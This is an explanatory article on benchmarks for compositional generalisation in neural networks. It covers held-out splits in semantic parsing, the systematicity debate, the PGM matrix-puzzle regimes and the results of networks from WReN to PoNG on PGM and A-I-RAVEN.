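# Benchmarks that withhold rule combinations: measuring compositional generalisation in neural networks

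## What a generalisation regime is and how one is built

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. Training gradually adjusts a large set of numbers in the program, called weights, until its outputs match the right answers in the examples. Researchers then usually want to know how well the network does on examples left out of training. A benchmark is a shared set of problems, with a fixed scoring method, for measuring this.

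Compositional generalisation is success on new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. Someone who knows the commands "step", "step twice" and "jump" can understand "jump twice" without having heard it. Benchmarks for this ability keep chosen combinations out of the training data and test on them, so a network cannot find the right answer by recall alone. A generalisation regime is a stated rule for how the test data differ from the training data. The word "regime" comes from *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Barrett, Hill and colleagues, 2018), which built a family of visual puzzles around the idea.

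### What a random split leaves open

Machine-learning researchers divide their data into three sets. They fit the model's weights on the training set, use the validation set (or development set) to make choices along the way, such as when to stop training, and compute the final score on the test set. Usually the division is random, which makes the test in-distribution, meaning that the test items are new but come from the same distribution as the training items.

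When the data contain near-copies, random splitting scatters them across the training, validation and test sets, as *SpanSeq* (2024) points out, and a network can then answer part of the test from memory. *Memorization vs. Generalization* (2021) cites a count showing that 58–71% of the test answers in three question-answering datasets also occur in the training data.

*Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2018) showed how well a system can score by recall alone. The task was to turn an English question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The team built a deliberately limited system that picks a query template from the training set for each new question and fills its slots with words from that question, so it cannot write a query of a new form. On the usual split, which divides the data by question, it still scored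 80% on questions about university courses, 57% on US geography and 95% on restaurants. The team then divided the data by query. They replaced names with variables, treated identical queries as one, and put each query, with all its questions, into a single set. On this split, the template system scored 0% on every dataset.

On a collection of flight-booking questions, the template system scored 46% on the usual split and a neural network with a copying mechanism scored 51%. On the split by query, they scored 0% and 32%. The usual split therefore showed only a five-point difference between a system that cannot recombine at all and one that sometimes can.

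Random splits are not always this weak. In a dataset of questions about academic papers, hardly any query occurred twice, so the two ways of splitting were nearly the same, and the same network scored 81% on one and 74% on the other. The weakness of a random split depends on how repetitive the data are, so researchers need to check each dataset for repetition.

### Two tasks that recur

Turning questions into SQL is one case of semantic parsing, which means translating a sentence into a formal expression of its meaning. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, used a notation from formal semantics. The sentence "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes:

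`*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2,x1) AND eat.theme(x2,x4)`

The numbers are word positions, counted from zero, so x1 is the hedgehog, x2 the eating and x4 the cake. The agent is the one who eats and the theme is what gets eaten. The asterisk marks "the cake" as definite, unlike "a hedgehog". A network takes the sentence and has to produce the whole expression.

The task suits recombination tests because a word contributes the same meaning wherever it appears in a sentence. In Kim and Linzen's training data, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject, but during testing the network must parse "The baby liked the hedgehog", where it is the object.

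The visual counterpart is the matrix puzzle, modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from the 1930s. The solver looks at a 3×3 grid of images with the last one missing and picks the missing image from a set of candidates, typically eight. Suppose the top row shows one, two and three shapes, the middle row two, three and four, and the bottom row four, five and a blank. The shapes also vary in size with no pattern, as a distraction. The rule is a progression on number, so the answer is the candidate with six shapes.

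Rules can also be logical. When XOR ("exclusive or") applies to position, the third image in a row has a shape wherever exactly one of the first two does. If the first image has shapes at the top left and the centre, and the second has them at the centre and the bottom right, the third has them at the top left and the bottom right.

Raven drew his puzzles by hand, but a program can generate millions of them. The correct answer to each generated puzzle is the one that fits the rule the program used to make it.

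### Building a regime in four steps

The recipe is much the same for sentences and for images.

1. List the parts and the rules that generate the data. For Barrett and colleagues' puzzles the unit is a triple: a rule, an object type and an attribute joined together, such as [progression, shape, colour].
2. Generate items from the list. Attributes outside the rule may vary at random, but the program has to make sure that they form no accidental pattern.
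3. Forbid some combinations in training, while keeping every part of them in training somewhere else.
4. Require at least one forbidden combination in every test item. Otherwise familiar items pad the score.

A toy example shows why the third step matters. In it, three rules can govern a row of a matrix puzzle: the value stays constant, it goes up in steps (progression), or the third value is the sum of the first two. Each rule can apply to any of three attributes, which gives nine kinds of puzzle, and one kind is held out.

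| Rule | Colour (shade of grey) | Size | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | training | training | training |
| Progression | training | **test only** | training |
| Sum | training | training | training |

Training still includes progression on colour and number, and the constant and sum rules on size. A network that has learned what a progression is and how to read size therefore has what it needs for the empty cell, progression on size, while a network that has stored a separate procedure for each of the eight filled cells does not.

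If the whole size column is held out, all three rules remain in training, but none of them governs size, so a solver can ignore size and still get every training puzzle right. The test puzzles then require it to use size, which training gave it no reason to learn. A network's failure here is weaker evidence that it cannot recombine, since it may never have learned that size is relevant. Barrett and colleagues would still count the failure as a real difference from people, because they argue that someone who can apply XOR to the colour of lines could almost certainly apply it to the colour of shapes.

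Both versions are out-of-distribution tests. Li (2022), in *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization*, describes the strict case, in which the test items have zero probability under the training distribution. Meeting that condition requires knowing what the training data contain. This is easy when a network starts from random weights and learns only from the benchmark, but much harder for a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large general corpus. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of 449 papers, therefore sorts experiments partly by where the shift falls, such as between training and test or between pretraining and test.

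### Four kinds of novelty

Holding out a cell tests systematicity, the ability to recombine known parts by known rules. In an example from Barrett and colleagues, a model is trained on photographs of flying seagulls, flying sparrows and nesting seagulls, then tested on nesting sparrows. Productivity is the ability to handle inputs longer or more deeply nested than any in training. For example, a network trained on sentences nested no more deeply than "Noah knew that the cat danced" would have to handle "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced".

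The remaining pair, interpolation and extrapolation, applies to attributes with an order, such as size. In interpolation, the test values lie between the training values, as when a model is trained on sizes 2, 4 and 6 and tested on 3 and 5. In extrapolation, they lie outside the training range, as when a model is trained on sizes 1 to 5 and tested on 6 to 10.

Generalisation regimes differ in difficulty. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) trained more than 2,000 models, using 17 methods, to predict properties such as shape, size and position from simple images. They built a random split and three others. One held out combinations (small hearts and large squares in training, small squares and large hearts at test), one held out values between those seen in training, and one held out values above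 a threshold. Accuracy generally fell on all three. On values beyond the training range, predictions shifted towards the average of the training values. When only one property was out of range, the models still predicted the image's other properties about as well as before.

The exception was a dataset of coloured objects in a room, where held-out combinations and in-between values caused little trouble. Schott and colleagues suspect this is because the wall, floor and object always occupy the same places, so a model can read the wall colour by looking at one spot. Even a strict regime can be easy when the images make each property simple to read.

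### Where the question came from

The worry predates today's neural networks. Their forerunners in the 1980s, called "connectionist" models, represented the mind as simple units joined by weighted links. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that such models could not explain human thought.

Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". This is what we would expect if people build sentences from shared words by shared rules. It would be a mystery if each sentence were an unanalysed whole, as in a tourist's phrase book, because anyone can learn one page of a phrase book and skip the next. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought shows the same pattern, since nobody can think that John loves the girl without being able to think the reverse, so thoughts must also have structured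 parts, which connectionist models lacked. They based their argument on this pattern, called systematicity, rather than on productivity, because a connectionist could deny that people have an unbounded capacity for sentences but not, they thought, that the capacities people do have are linked in this way.

They allowed one exception, that a network might implement a symbol system as a chip implements a program, but the explanation would then lie in the symbols. Paul Smolensky, one of their main opponents, rejected their bleak conclusion but agreed that systematicity comes automatically in symbolic systems and takes ingenuity to achieve in networks.

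Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) argue in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that a benchmark can settle less of this than people often assume. They imagine a language with exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table with four entries would handle it perfectly but wouldn't explain why every speaker has all four sentences and never just three. The 1988 challenge was to provide that explanation, and a test score measures only behaviour. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that success on a task supports a claim about inner structure only if the task demands that structure. If a model fails, the structure may be missing, or another part of the system may be blocking its use.

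Robert Hadley turned the dispute into something testable by asking exactly how new the test sentences are. Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, distinguished three grades:

- Weak systematicity: the network handles new sentences, but every word has already occurred in training in every position it can take.
- Quasi-systematicity: the same, extended to sentences inside sentences. "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom" is fair game if "Tom" has been the object of some simple sentence, such as "Jane saw Tom".
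- Strong systematicity: the network handles words in positions where they never occurred in training.

If the rows of the toy table are words and the columns are sentence positions, a test of weak systematicity uses only words in positions where they appeared in training, so only the whole sentence is new. A test of strong systematicity leaves a cell empty in training and tests the model on that word in that position. Hadley held that people, including small children, show strong systematicity. For example, a girl who has just had an otter pointed out to her may soon say "this otter is chasing the other one", though she has never heard "otter" as a subject.

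Hadley then showed that a random test set almost never tests more than weak generalisation. One well-known network of the time had learned from 1,750 of the 2,000 sentences that could be built from ten nouns and ten verbs, and it got 97% of the remaining 250 right. Any given word fills any given position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. Training could have missed a word in one of its positions only if all 200 of those sentences were among the 250 test sentences, which is extremely unlikely if the test set was chosen at random, as Hadley had reason to think. The network had therefore generalised, but only in the weak sense. Kim and Linzen recount that by 1994 he had concluded that none of the networks he had examined showed as much systematicity as people do.

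### How to read a score

With eight candidates, random guessing gets 12.5% of matrix puzzles right. The practical baseline can be higher because the candidates themselves may contain clues to the answer. When Barrett and colleagues trained a network on the eight candidate images without the grid, it got 22.4% right. In semantic parsing, the network writes out the whole answer, so chance accuracy is practically zero.

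The generalisation gap is accuracy on in-distribution validation items minus accuracy on the held-out test items. Kim and Linzen's networks, for example, scored 96–99% on new sentences from the training distribution and 16–35% on sentences that needed a held-out combination. Without the validation score, the low test score could just mean that the networks had never learned the task.

The gap between validation and test scores can also mislead. On puzzles that tested interpolation, Barrett and colleagues' best network scored 79.0% in validation and 64.4% at test, a gap of 14.6 points. When they also trained it to name the rule, object and attribute behind each puzzle, the scores rose to 92.3% and 67.4%. The gap widened to 24.9 points even though the network had improved on the held-out puzzles. Barrett and colleagues point out that raw test scores can't be compared across regimes either,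 because one regime's test puzzles may be inherently harder than another's.

Finally, a seed is the random starting point of a training run. In Kim and Linzen's experiments, it fixed the initial weights and the order of the training examples, and they ran every experiment with five seeds. Scores on ordinary test sentences barely changed from run to run, but scores on held-out combinations varied with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points, even with the same network design and data. The training data do not determine how a network behaves out of distribution, so chance has more influence there.

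Averages over random seeds also need care. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined networks that had to add numbers longer than those in training. The runs fell into two clusters, successes and failures, so the mean could fall between them, where there were hardly any runs. Small differences between models may also be noise. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) tested language models with 4, 8 and 32 billion weights on newly composed programs, allowing 64 attempts at each. The models solved 17.0%, 18.3% and 25.4% respectively. The 8-billion-weight model's score has a spread of 3.0 points, more than twice its 1.3-point lead over the smallest model.

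## The eight regimes of the PGM matrix puzzles

Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind built Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), a suite of matrix puzzles with eight generalisation regimes. Each regime has its own training set of 1.2 million puzzles and its own validation and test sets, and a network is trained on each regime separately. Other groups have since trained their own networks on the same sets, so readers can compare scores to see which regimes have become easier since 2018.

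### From triples to pictures

A puzzle begins as a structure, a set of one to four triples. Each triple combines one of five rules, one of two object types (shapes or lines) and one of five attributes (size, type, colour, position or number). Progression and XOR work as in the earlier examples. Under OR, the third image in a row has whatever either of the first two has, and under AND it has only what both have. Under consistent union, the three images take their values from one common set, such as a square, a circle and a triangle, in any order. A rule can apply along the rows or down the columns.

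In principle this gives 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 triples, but many of them make no sense. Lines have no size, number or position here, and it is hard to say what a progression over types of line would be. The program allows 29:

| Object and attribute | Possible values | Rules that can govern it |
|---|---|---|
| Shape size | 10 sizes | all five |
| Shape colour | 10 shades of grey | all five |
| Shape type | 7, from circle to star | all five |
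| Shape number | 0 to 9 | progression, consistent union |
| Shape position | 9 places | XOR, OR, AND |
| Line colour | 10 shades of grey | all five |
| Line type | 6, such as vertical or diamond | all except progression |

The program never puts a number rule and a position rule into the same puzzle, because number and position depend on each other. For example, a row that gains a shape in each image cannot also follow XOR on where the shapes are.

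One of the paper's sample puzzles has the structure [progression, shape, number] and [XOR, line, type]. To build a puzzle like this, the program first chooses values that obey both rules. Suppose the three images in the bottom row have two, three and four shapes. The first also has a vertical and a horizontal line, and the second has a vertical line and a circle, which counts as a type of line as well as a type of shape. XOR removes the vertical line because both images have it, so the missing third image must contain a horizontal line and a circle along with its four shapes.

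Attributes that no rule governs, such as the size of the shapes and the colour of the lines, keep a single value across the whole grid in the plain setting and vary at random in the distracting setting. The best network in the study solved 78.3% of test puzzles without distraction but only 62.6% with it. The study's main results all include distraction.

Finally, the program draws each image at 80 by 80 pixels. The network receives only the pixels of the eight grid images and the eight candidates. In the example, a candidate with four shapes and a vertical line would obey the number rule but break the line rule, so a solver that had found only the number rule could not reject it.

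### What each regime holds out

- Neutral: any of the 29 triples can occur in training and at test. The test images are new but the kinds of structure are not, so this is the in-distribution baseline.
- Interpolation: colour and size each have ten values in order. Training uses the even-numbered values and the test uses the odd-numbered ones.
- Extrapolation: training uses the lower half of the ten values and the test uses the upper half.
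- Held-out attribute pairs: every puzzle has at least two triples. There are 20 pairs of attributes that rules can govern together, and 16 of them occur in training. Every test puzzle contains one of the other four.
- Held-out triple pairs: every puzzle again has at least two triples. Of the 400 possible pairs of triples, 360 are for training and 40 for the test.
- Held-out triples: seven of the 29 triples never occur in training, and every test puzzle contains at least one of them.
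- Held-out line-type: in training, no rule ever governs the type of the lines. In every test puzzle, one does.
- Held-out shape-colour: the same, for the colour of the shapes.

The counts make sense if an "attribute" is a row of the table above, so that shape colour and line colour are two different attributes. Seven rows make 21 pairs, and the ban on combining number with position leaves 20. The 29 triples make 406 pairs, and excluding the six that combine number with position leaves 400. The seven held-out triples were chosen at random, with each attribute represented once.

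In the interpolation and extrapolation regimes, every puzzle has a rule on colour or size, so a network cannot avoid the new values by using other rules.

In the toy table from the previous section, holding out triples empties individual cells, while holding out shape-colour or line-type empties a whole column. The two regimes for pairs leave every cell filled and only stop certain cells from appearing together in one puzzle.

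### The Wild Relation Network

Standard image networks did badly even on the neutral regime. A simple convolutional network, which scans an image for local patterns, got 33.0% of the test puzzles right, and ResNet-50, a much deeper convolutional network, got 42.0%. Barrett and colleagues then designed their own network, the Wild Relation Network (WReN), named after Mary Wild, who worked on the original matrices with her husband, John Raven.

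WReN takes one candidate at a time, puts it into the empty place in the grid and computes a score for how well it fits:

1. A small convolutional network turns each of the nine images into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and attaches a label for the image's place in the puzzle.
2. A second small network, g, takes the vectors two at a time and produces a new vector for each pair.
3. WReN adds up the results for all the pairs, and a third network, f, turns the sum into a single score.

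For candidate number k, the score is

`s_k = f( Σ g(y, z) )`

where y and z each run over the nine vectors, eight from the grid and one from the candidate. That makes 81 ordered pairs, counting each image paired with itself. After eight rounds, one for each candidate, a standard function called softmax turns the eight scores into probabilities, and the candidate with the highest one is the answer.

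The design suits the task because a rule is a relation between images, and g always works on two images at once. WReN also uses the same weights for every pair and every candidate, so it does not have to relearn the same comparison. It scored 62.6% on the neutral regime. To find out how much of this result came from scoring candidates one by one, the team built a ResNet that did the same, and it reached 48.0%. Most of WReN's improvement over ResNet-50 must therefore come from something else, most likely the comparison of images in pairs.

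Even on the neutral regime, WReN was much better at some puzzles than others. Among puzzles with a single rule, it solved 80.1% of those about the number of shapes but only 26.4% of those about their size. It solved 68.5% of all single-rule puzzles, 51.1% of those with two rules and 44.5% of those with three. Accuracy rose slightly to 48.4% with four rules, perhaps because each extra rule also gives more evidence for the answer.

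### How WReN did on the eight regimes

The table gives WReN's accuracy in per cent, ordered by the generalisation gap. The last column comes from a second version of the network, which also learned to identify the rules.

| Regime | Validation | Test | Gap | Test, with rule labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 63.0 | 62.6 | 0.4 | 76.9 |
| Interpolation | 79.0 | 64.4 | 14.6 | 67.4 |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 46.7 | 27.2 | 19.5 | 51.7 |
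| Held-out triple pairs | 63.9 | 41.9 | 22.0 | 56.3 |
| Held-out triples | 63.4 | 19.0 | 44.4 | 20.1 |
| Held-out line-type | 59.5 | 14.4 | 45.1 | 16.4 |
| Held-out shape-colour | 59.1 | 12.5 | 46.6 | 13.0 |
| Extrapolation | 69.3 | 17.2 | 52.1 | 15.5 |

WReN scored exactly at chance on the held-out shape-colour regime, and on both attribute regimes it did no better than a network given the candidate answers but not the grid. It lost about 20 points on the two regimes for pairs but stayed well above chance, so it had not simply stored each combination of rules as a separate pattern. Barrett and colleagues concluded that WReN could combine familiar triples but was much worse at working out an unfamiliar triple from its familiar parts.

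The test column is not a reliable ranking of how hard each kind of generalisation is because, as the team warns about comparing regimes, each test set concentrates on whatever its regime holds out. The puzzles also differ in ways unrelated to generalisation. WReN's validation score is 16 points higher on interpolation than on neutral because colour and size have only half as many values in the interpolation regime, which makes the puzzles simpler. The regimes for pairs consist entirely of puzzles with two or more rules, whereas the neutral regime includes single-rule puzzles.

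The gap corrects for some of this, but the validation puzzles never contain the held-out material. If shape colour is hard to read, the test puzzles would be harder than the validation puzzles even for a network trained on everything. A cleaner check would be to train a network on all 29 triples and score it on the same test puzzles. Comparing two networks on one regime avoids the problem, because the test puzzles are the same for both.

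### Training on rule labels

Barrett and colleagues suspected that a network would generalise better if it also had to state which rules, objects and attributes each puzzle used. The program that generates the puzzles already has this information, so the labels require no extra work.

The label is a string of 12 digits, one each for shape, line, colour, number, position, size, type, progression, XOR, OR, AND and consistent union. A digit is 1 if the item occurs anywhere in the puzzle. For example, [progression, shape, colour] gives 101000010000 and [progression, shape, number] gives 100100010000, and a puzzle with both has the label 101100010000. WReN predicts the twelve digits along with the answer, and training minimises a combined error:

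`total error = answer error + β × label error`

The number β sets how much the labels count. It was 0 in the original experiment and 10 in this one.

The label describes the puzzle only partially. For the earlier example, it would mark shape, line, number, type, progression and XOR, but not show that the progression applies to number and the XOR to line type.

The labels raised test accuracy a great deal in some regimes, from 27.2% to 51.7% on held-out attribute pairs, from 41.9% to 56.3% on held-out triple pairs, and by about 14 points on neutral. They had almost no effect on held-out triples (19.0% to 20.1%) or shape-colour (12.5% to 13.0%). On extrapolation, accuracy rose from 69.3% to 93.6% on the validation puzzles, which use small, familiar values, but fell from 17.2% to 15.5% on the test puzzles.

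The predicted labels also partly show where WReN went wrong. It chose the right answer in 87.4% of cases when its label was correct and in 34.8% when it was not. The gap was largest for the rule, where accuracy was 86.8% when the network named the rule correctly and 32.1% when it did not. For the object type, the figures were 78.2% and 62.2%. This is a correlation, and a difficult puzzle could cause both a wrong label and a wrong answer.

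### What later networks can do

Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025), in *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks*, compared seven later networks on all eight regimes. The table below shows the best result for each regime beside WReN's score when trained without rule labels. The last column gives the scores of DIO, a network that Yuan and Song (2025) trained with rule labels.

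| Regime | WReN, 2018 | Best of the seven | DIO with rule labels, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 62.6 | 99.1 (DRNet, 2024) | 99.6 |
| Held-out triple pairs | 41.9 | 97.7 (PoNG, 2025) | 98.3 |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 27.2 | 93.7 (DRNet, 2024) | 98.3 |
| Interpolation | 64.4 | 91.6 (Slot Abstractor, 2024) | 93.2 |
| Held-out triples | 19.0 | 48.8 (DRNet, 2024) | 28.8 |
| Extrapolation | 17.2 | 39.3 (Slot Abstractor, 2024) | 13.8 |
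| Held-out line-type | 14.4 | 30.1 (MRNet, 2021) | 27.2 |
| Held-out shape-colour | 12.5 | 16.9 (MRNet, 2021) | 14.4 |

The neutral regime and both regimes for pairs are close to solved. Networks solve at best about half of the puzzles in the held-out triples regime. A network from 2021 has the highest scores on both attribute regimes, but on shape-colour it scores only 4.4 points above chance. DRNet almost never fails on the neutral regime but gets 13.1% on shape-colour.

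The scores in the middle column come from more than one network. DRNet has the highest average over the eight regimes, 58.3%, followed by PoNG with 57.3%. These averages are not very informative, though, because they mix scores near 100% with scores near chance.

#### How much of the progress depends on labels

PoNG, Małkiński and Mańdziuk's own network, applies one set of weights to every row of the grid and another to every pair of rows. It trains on rule labels as well as answers. Networks trained without rule labels have done less well on held-out pairs. *Slot Abstractors* (Mondal, Cohen and Webb, 2024) compares its own network with others, all trained without rule labels, and the best results were 78.3% on triple pairs and 63.4% on attribute pairs.

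DIO allows a more direct comparison, because Yuan and Song trained it both ways. The labelled version has a reference vector for each kind of rule, and training pulls the network's internal representation of a puzzle's rules towards the matching vectors. Accuracy in per cent was as follows:

| Regime | DIO without labels | DIO with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out triple pairs | 45.5 | 98.3 |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 29.9 | 98.3 |
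| Interpolation | 82.0 | 93.2 |
| Held-out triples | 23.3 | 28.8 |
| Held-out line-type | 26.5 | 27.2 |
| Held-out shape-colour | 13.6 | 14.4 |
| Extrapolation | 18.8 | 13.8 |

These results repeat WReN's pattern from 2018, including the small loss on extrapolation, but with much larger gains on pairs. *Johnny* (Song and Yuan, 2025) reports nearly the same figures for another network. With labels, accuracy in both regimes for pairs rises to 98.0%, while extrapolation falls from 18.7% to 13.0%. The same two researchers wrote both papers and used similar labelling methods, so the results are weaker evidence than two independent replications would be.

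Without labels, DIO scored 98.1% on the neutral regime and 29.9% on held-out attribute pairs. A network can therefore score almost perfectly in distribution even if the rules it learned are tied to the combinations in its training data.

Labels help with held-out pairs because all 29 triples still occur in training. A network that learns to recognise each triple regardless of what else is in the puzzle has everything it needs for the test, and labels train it to do this. Labels hardly help in the other held-out regimes, because the test requires a triple that has no examples in training and therefore no labels.

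Song and Yuan (2024), in *Supplementary Results for Funny-Valen-Tine*, trained a network called Valen with labels, then reset the two parts that extract the rules and check their consistency, and trained it again. They hoped Valen would still separate one rule from another but lose its bias towards the rules in its training data. It scored 96.2% on triple pairs and 96.9% on attribute pairs, but 28.1% on held-out triples, 21.4% on line-type and 12.8% on shape-colour.

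#### Three degrees of novelty

The results suggest that success depends on how much of a rule's application is new. Combining two known triples in one puzzle is nearly solved. Applying a known rule to an attribute that other rules governed in training works about half the time in the best case. Applying a rule to an attribute that no rule governed in training mostly fails.

The amount of withheld material doesn't explain this. The held-out triples regime removes seven triples from training, whereas shape-colour removes five and line-type only four. The attribute regimes differ in that training gives a network no reason to use the attribute at all. The problem is worse in the distracting puzzles, where the colour of the shapes varies at random and a network does better if it learns to ignore it.

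The middling scores also need caution, because a test puzzle must contain at least one held-out triple but can contain familiar ones too. If a puzzle combines a familiar number rule with a held-out rule on line type, a network can use the number rule to discard some candidates and guess among the rest, scoring above chance without applying the held-out rule. This could explain part of the 30.1% on line-type and part of the 48.8% on held-out triples.

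Another reason small differences between networks mean little here is that Mondal and colleagues report one training run per regime, so their results don't show how much the scores would vary with the seed. A difference such as 14.3% against 12.6% on shape-colour could easily be chance.

In *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci (2026) still describe PGM as a benchmark on which networks score near the maximum in-distribution but near chance on extrapolation and held-out attributes. They call this gap one of the field's central problems.

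### Is the extrapolation failure one of perception?

Extrapolation puzzles have the same rules and structures as interpolation puzzles and differ only in the range of values. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggested that WReN might have failed because it could not perceive sizes and shades outside the range it saw in training, and not because it could not reason about them. If the network's image encoder maps every large shape to roughly the same vector, the later layers cannot recover the progression in size.

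Some evidence fits this. Schott and colleagues' networks, which were not solving puzzles, also drifted towards familiar values when tested beyond the training range. WReN also had trouble with size in the neutral regime, where it had trained on the full range of sizes.

The Slot Abstractor comes closer to a test of the idea. It has two separate parts. The first learns to break each image into "slots", ideally one for each object, by reconstructing images. The second compares the objects' features and passes on only the results of the comparisons, so the rules it learns do not depend on particular shades or sizes. Mondal and colleagues trained the first part on images from the neutral regime and then froze it. Those images include the full range of colours and sizes, so in the extrapolation test, only the second part had not been trained on the upper half of the range.

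It scored 39.3%, more than twice WReN's 17.2%, as one would expect if perception were part of the problem. But one part of the system had already trained on the held-out values, so the score does not strictly measure extrapolation.

But perception is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The Slot Abstractor still got six in ten extrapolation puzzles wrong, although it solved 91.6% of the interpolation puzzles. STSN, an earlier network from the same group, starts from image-reading weights trained in the same way, but it keeps adjusting them during the task and has a more conventional reasoning part. It scored only 20.4% on extrapolation, so early exposure to the full range did not help much by itself. The Slot Abstractor's advantage could come from freezing the image-reading weights, from how its reasoning part makes comparisons, or from both, and these scores don't show which.

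Unfamiliar values cannot explain the failure on held-out shape-colour, because the shades in that regime are not new. A network could still fail at the perceptual stage by learning to discard the colour of shapes as irrelevant. The Slot Abstractor should be protected against this, since its first part had to retain the shades to reconstruct the images, and freezing that part prevented later training from removing them. It still scored 14.3%. In this network, at least, the shades were probably available to the reasoning part, which did not apply its rules to them.

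## Smaller visual suites that withhold rules from chosen attributes

PGM's two attribute regimes leave an attribute without any rule in training. A less drastic design includes one rule for the attribute in training and withholds the others. *A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2024) uses this design in ten regimes built from I-RAVEN, a set of 70,000 matrix puzzles that corrects a bias in the answer choices of the older RAVEN set. Each regime has 42,000 training puzzles, compared with PGM's 1.2 million, which makes training many networks with several seeds practical.

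### One rule in training, the other three at test

I-RAVEN has five attributes (position, number, type, size and colour) and four rules (constant, progression, arithmetic and distribute three). Constant and progression work as in the earlier examples. Under arithmetic, the third value in a row is the sum or difference of the first two. Under distribute three, every row contains the same three values in varying order.

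In I-RAVEN itself, any rule can govern any attribute in training, validation and test alike. Each regime of the new suite, A-I-RAVEN, changes this for a set A* of held-out attributes. If R(a, s) stands for the rules that may govern attribute a in split s, then

```
R(a, s) = only r*(a)               if a is in A* and s is training or validation
R(a, s) = every rule except r*(a)  if a is in A* and s is test
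R(a, s) = all four rules           if a is not in A*
```

where r*(a) is the one rule that governs a during training.

In the regime called A/Color, the held-out attribute is colour and r* is the constant rule. If every image contains one shape and the shades of grey are numbered from light to dark, a training puzzle might have the shades 2, 2, 2 in the top row, 7, 7, 7 in the middle row and 4, 4 and a blank in the bottom row, while the shapes grow along each row. The answer then has shade 4 and the largest size. A test puzzle might have the shades 1, 2, 3 in the top row, 3, 4, 5 in the middle row and 5, 6 and a blank in the bottom row, so the answer needs shade 7. The training puzzles include progressions of size and all of these shades, but no progressions of shade.

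Two strategies fit every training puzzle here. A solver can work out the colour rule from the first two rows and continue it, or it can assume that colour never changes along a row. Only the first strategy works on the test puzzles.

The four primary regimes, A/Color, A/Size, A/Type and A/Position, all use the constant rule in training. A/Position also covers number, because adding objects to an image changes which positions they fill. Three of the six extended regimes, A/ColorSize, A/ColorType and A/SizeType, hold out two attributes. The other three hold out only colour but use a different rule in training. In A/Color-Progression, colour always follows a progression in training and never does at test. A/Color-Arithmetic and A/Color-DistributeThree work the same way with their own rules.

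The two-attribute regimes are much stricter than PGM's "held-out attribute pairs", despite the similar name. PGM's training puzzles apply the usual rules to each attribute, but never to both in the same puzzle. In A/ColorType, colour and type stay constant along each row throughout training and change only in the test.

### Results for 13 networks and for PoNG

Małkiński and Mańdziuk trained 13 networks from earlier papers on every regime, using rule labels and three seeds each. The table shows mean test accuracy (%) for the three strongest and for Małkiński and Mańdziuk's own network, PoNG.

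| Regime | SCL | DRNet | RelBase | PoNG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-RAVEN (nothing held out) | 83.4 | 90.9 | 89.6 | 95.9 |
| A/Position | 76.7 | 77.5 | 76.6 | 79.3 |
| A/Color | 65.1 | 70.0 | 67.4 | 80.3 |
| A/Size | 65.6 | 54.3 | 51.1 | 73.5 |
| A/Type | 49.5 | 44.3 | 44.1 | 59.4 |
| A/ColorSize | 40.8 | 38.3 | 36.6 | 44.7 |
| A/SizeType | 33.5 | 31.6 | 31.1 | 32.1 |
| A/ColorType | 32.0 | 29.5 | 29.7 | 34.3 |
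| A/Color-Progression | 75.6 | 72.8 | 73.0 | 81.4 |
| A/Color-Arithmetic | 60.0 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 70.0 |
| A/Color-DistributeThree | 63.9 | 63.2 | 65.7 | 81.3 |

Of the original 13 models, SCL, a small network from 2020, had the best average score over the ten regimes. It scored 83.4% on I-RAVEN, 49.5% on A/Type and 32.0% on A/ColorType. On the validation puzzles of the last two regimes it scored 95.9% and 96.4%, so the generalisation gaps are 46 and 64 points. The validation scores are higher than its I-RAVEN score, probably because an attribute that never changes makes a puzzle simpler.

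MRNet, one of the weaker networks, scored 93.0% on the validation puzzles of A/Type but only 2.7% on test puzzles with a single shape per image, far below the 12.5% expected from guessing. A network can only score this low if it systematically rejects the right answer. MRNet had apparently learned that the type of shape stays the same along a row, and it picked candidates that fit that rule.

PoNG beat the earlier networks in nine of the ten regimes and trailed slightly on A/SizeType, by an amount within the spread between seeds. It still gets four in ten puzzles wrong on A/Type and more than half wrong when two attributes are held out. Its 80.3% on A/Color is far above the best PGM score on held-out shape-colour, 16.9%. One likely reason is that the constant rule still makes colour matter in training, since a candidate answer of the wrong shade breaks the rule, whereas in PGM a network does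 better if it ignores the colour of shapes. The suites also differ in other ways, and in both, the familiar rules in a puzzle can lift a score above chance.

Małkiński and Mańdziuk also tested PoNG with parts removed. One part rescales the features of each image against those of other images in the same puzzle, so that later layers work with relative values. Without it, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 66.6% on A/Size and from 80.3% to 75.4% on A/Color, but stayed at 96% on I-RAVEN. Rescaling therefore seems to help specifically with held-out rules, although scores in these two regimes vary by 3 to 4 points between seeds. Training without rule labels lowered accuracy by 10 points on A/Type and 16 on I-RAVEN, so here the labels were at least as useful for familiar combinations as for new ones.

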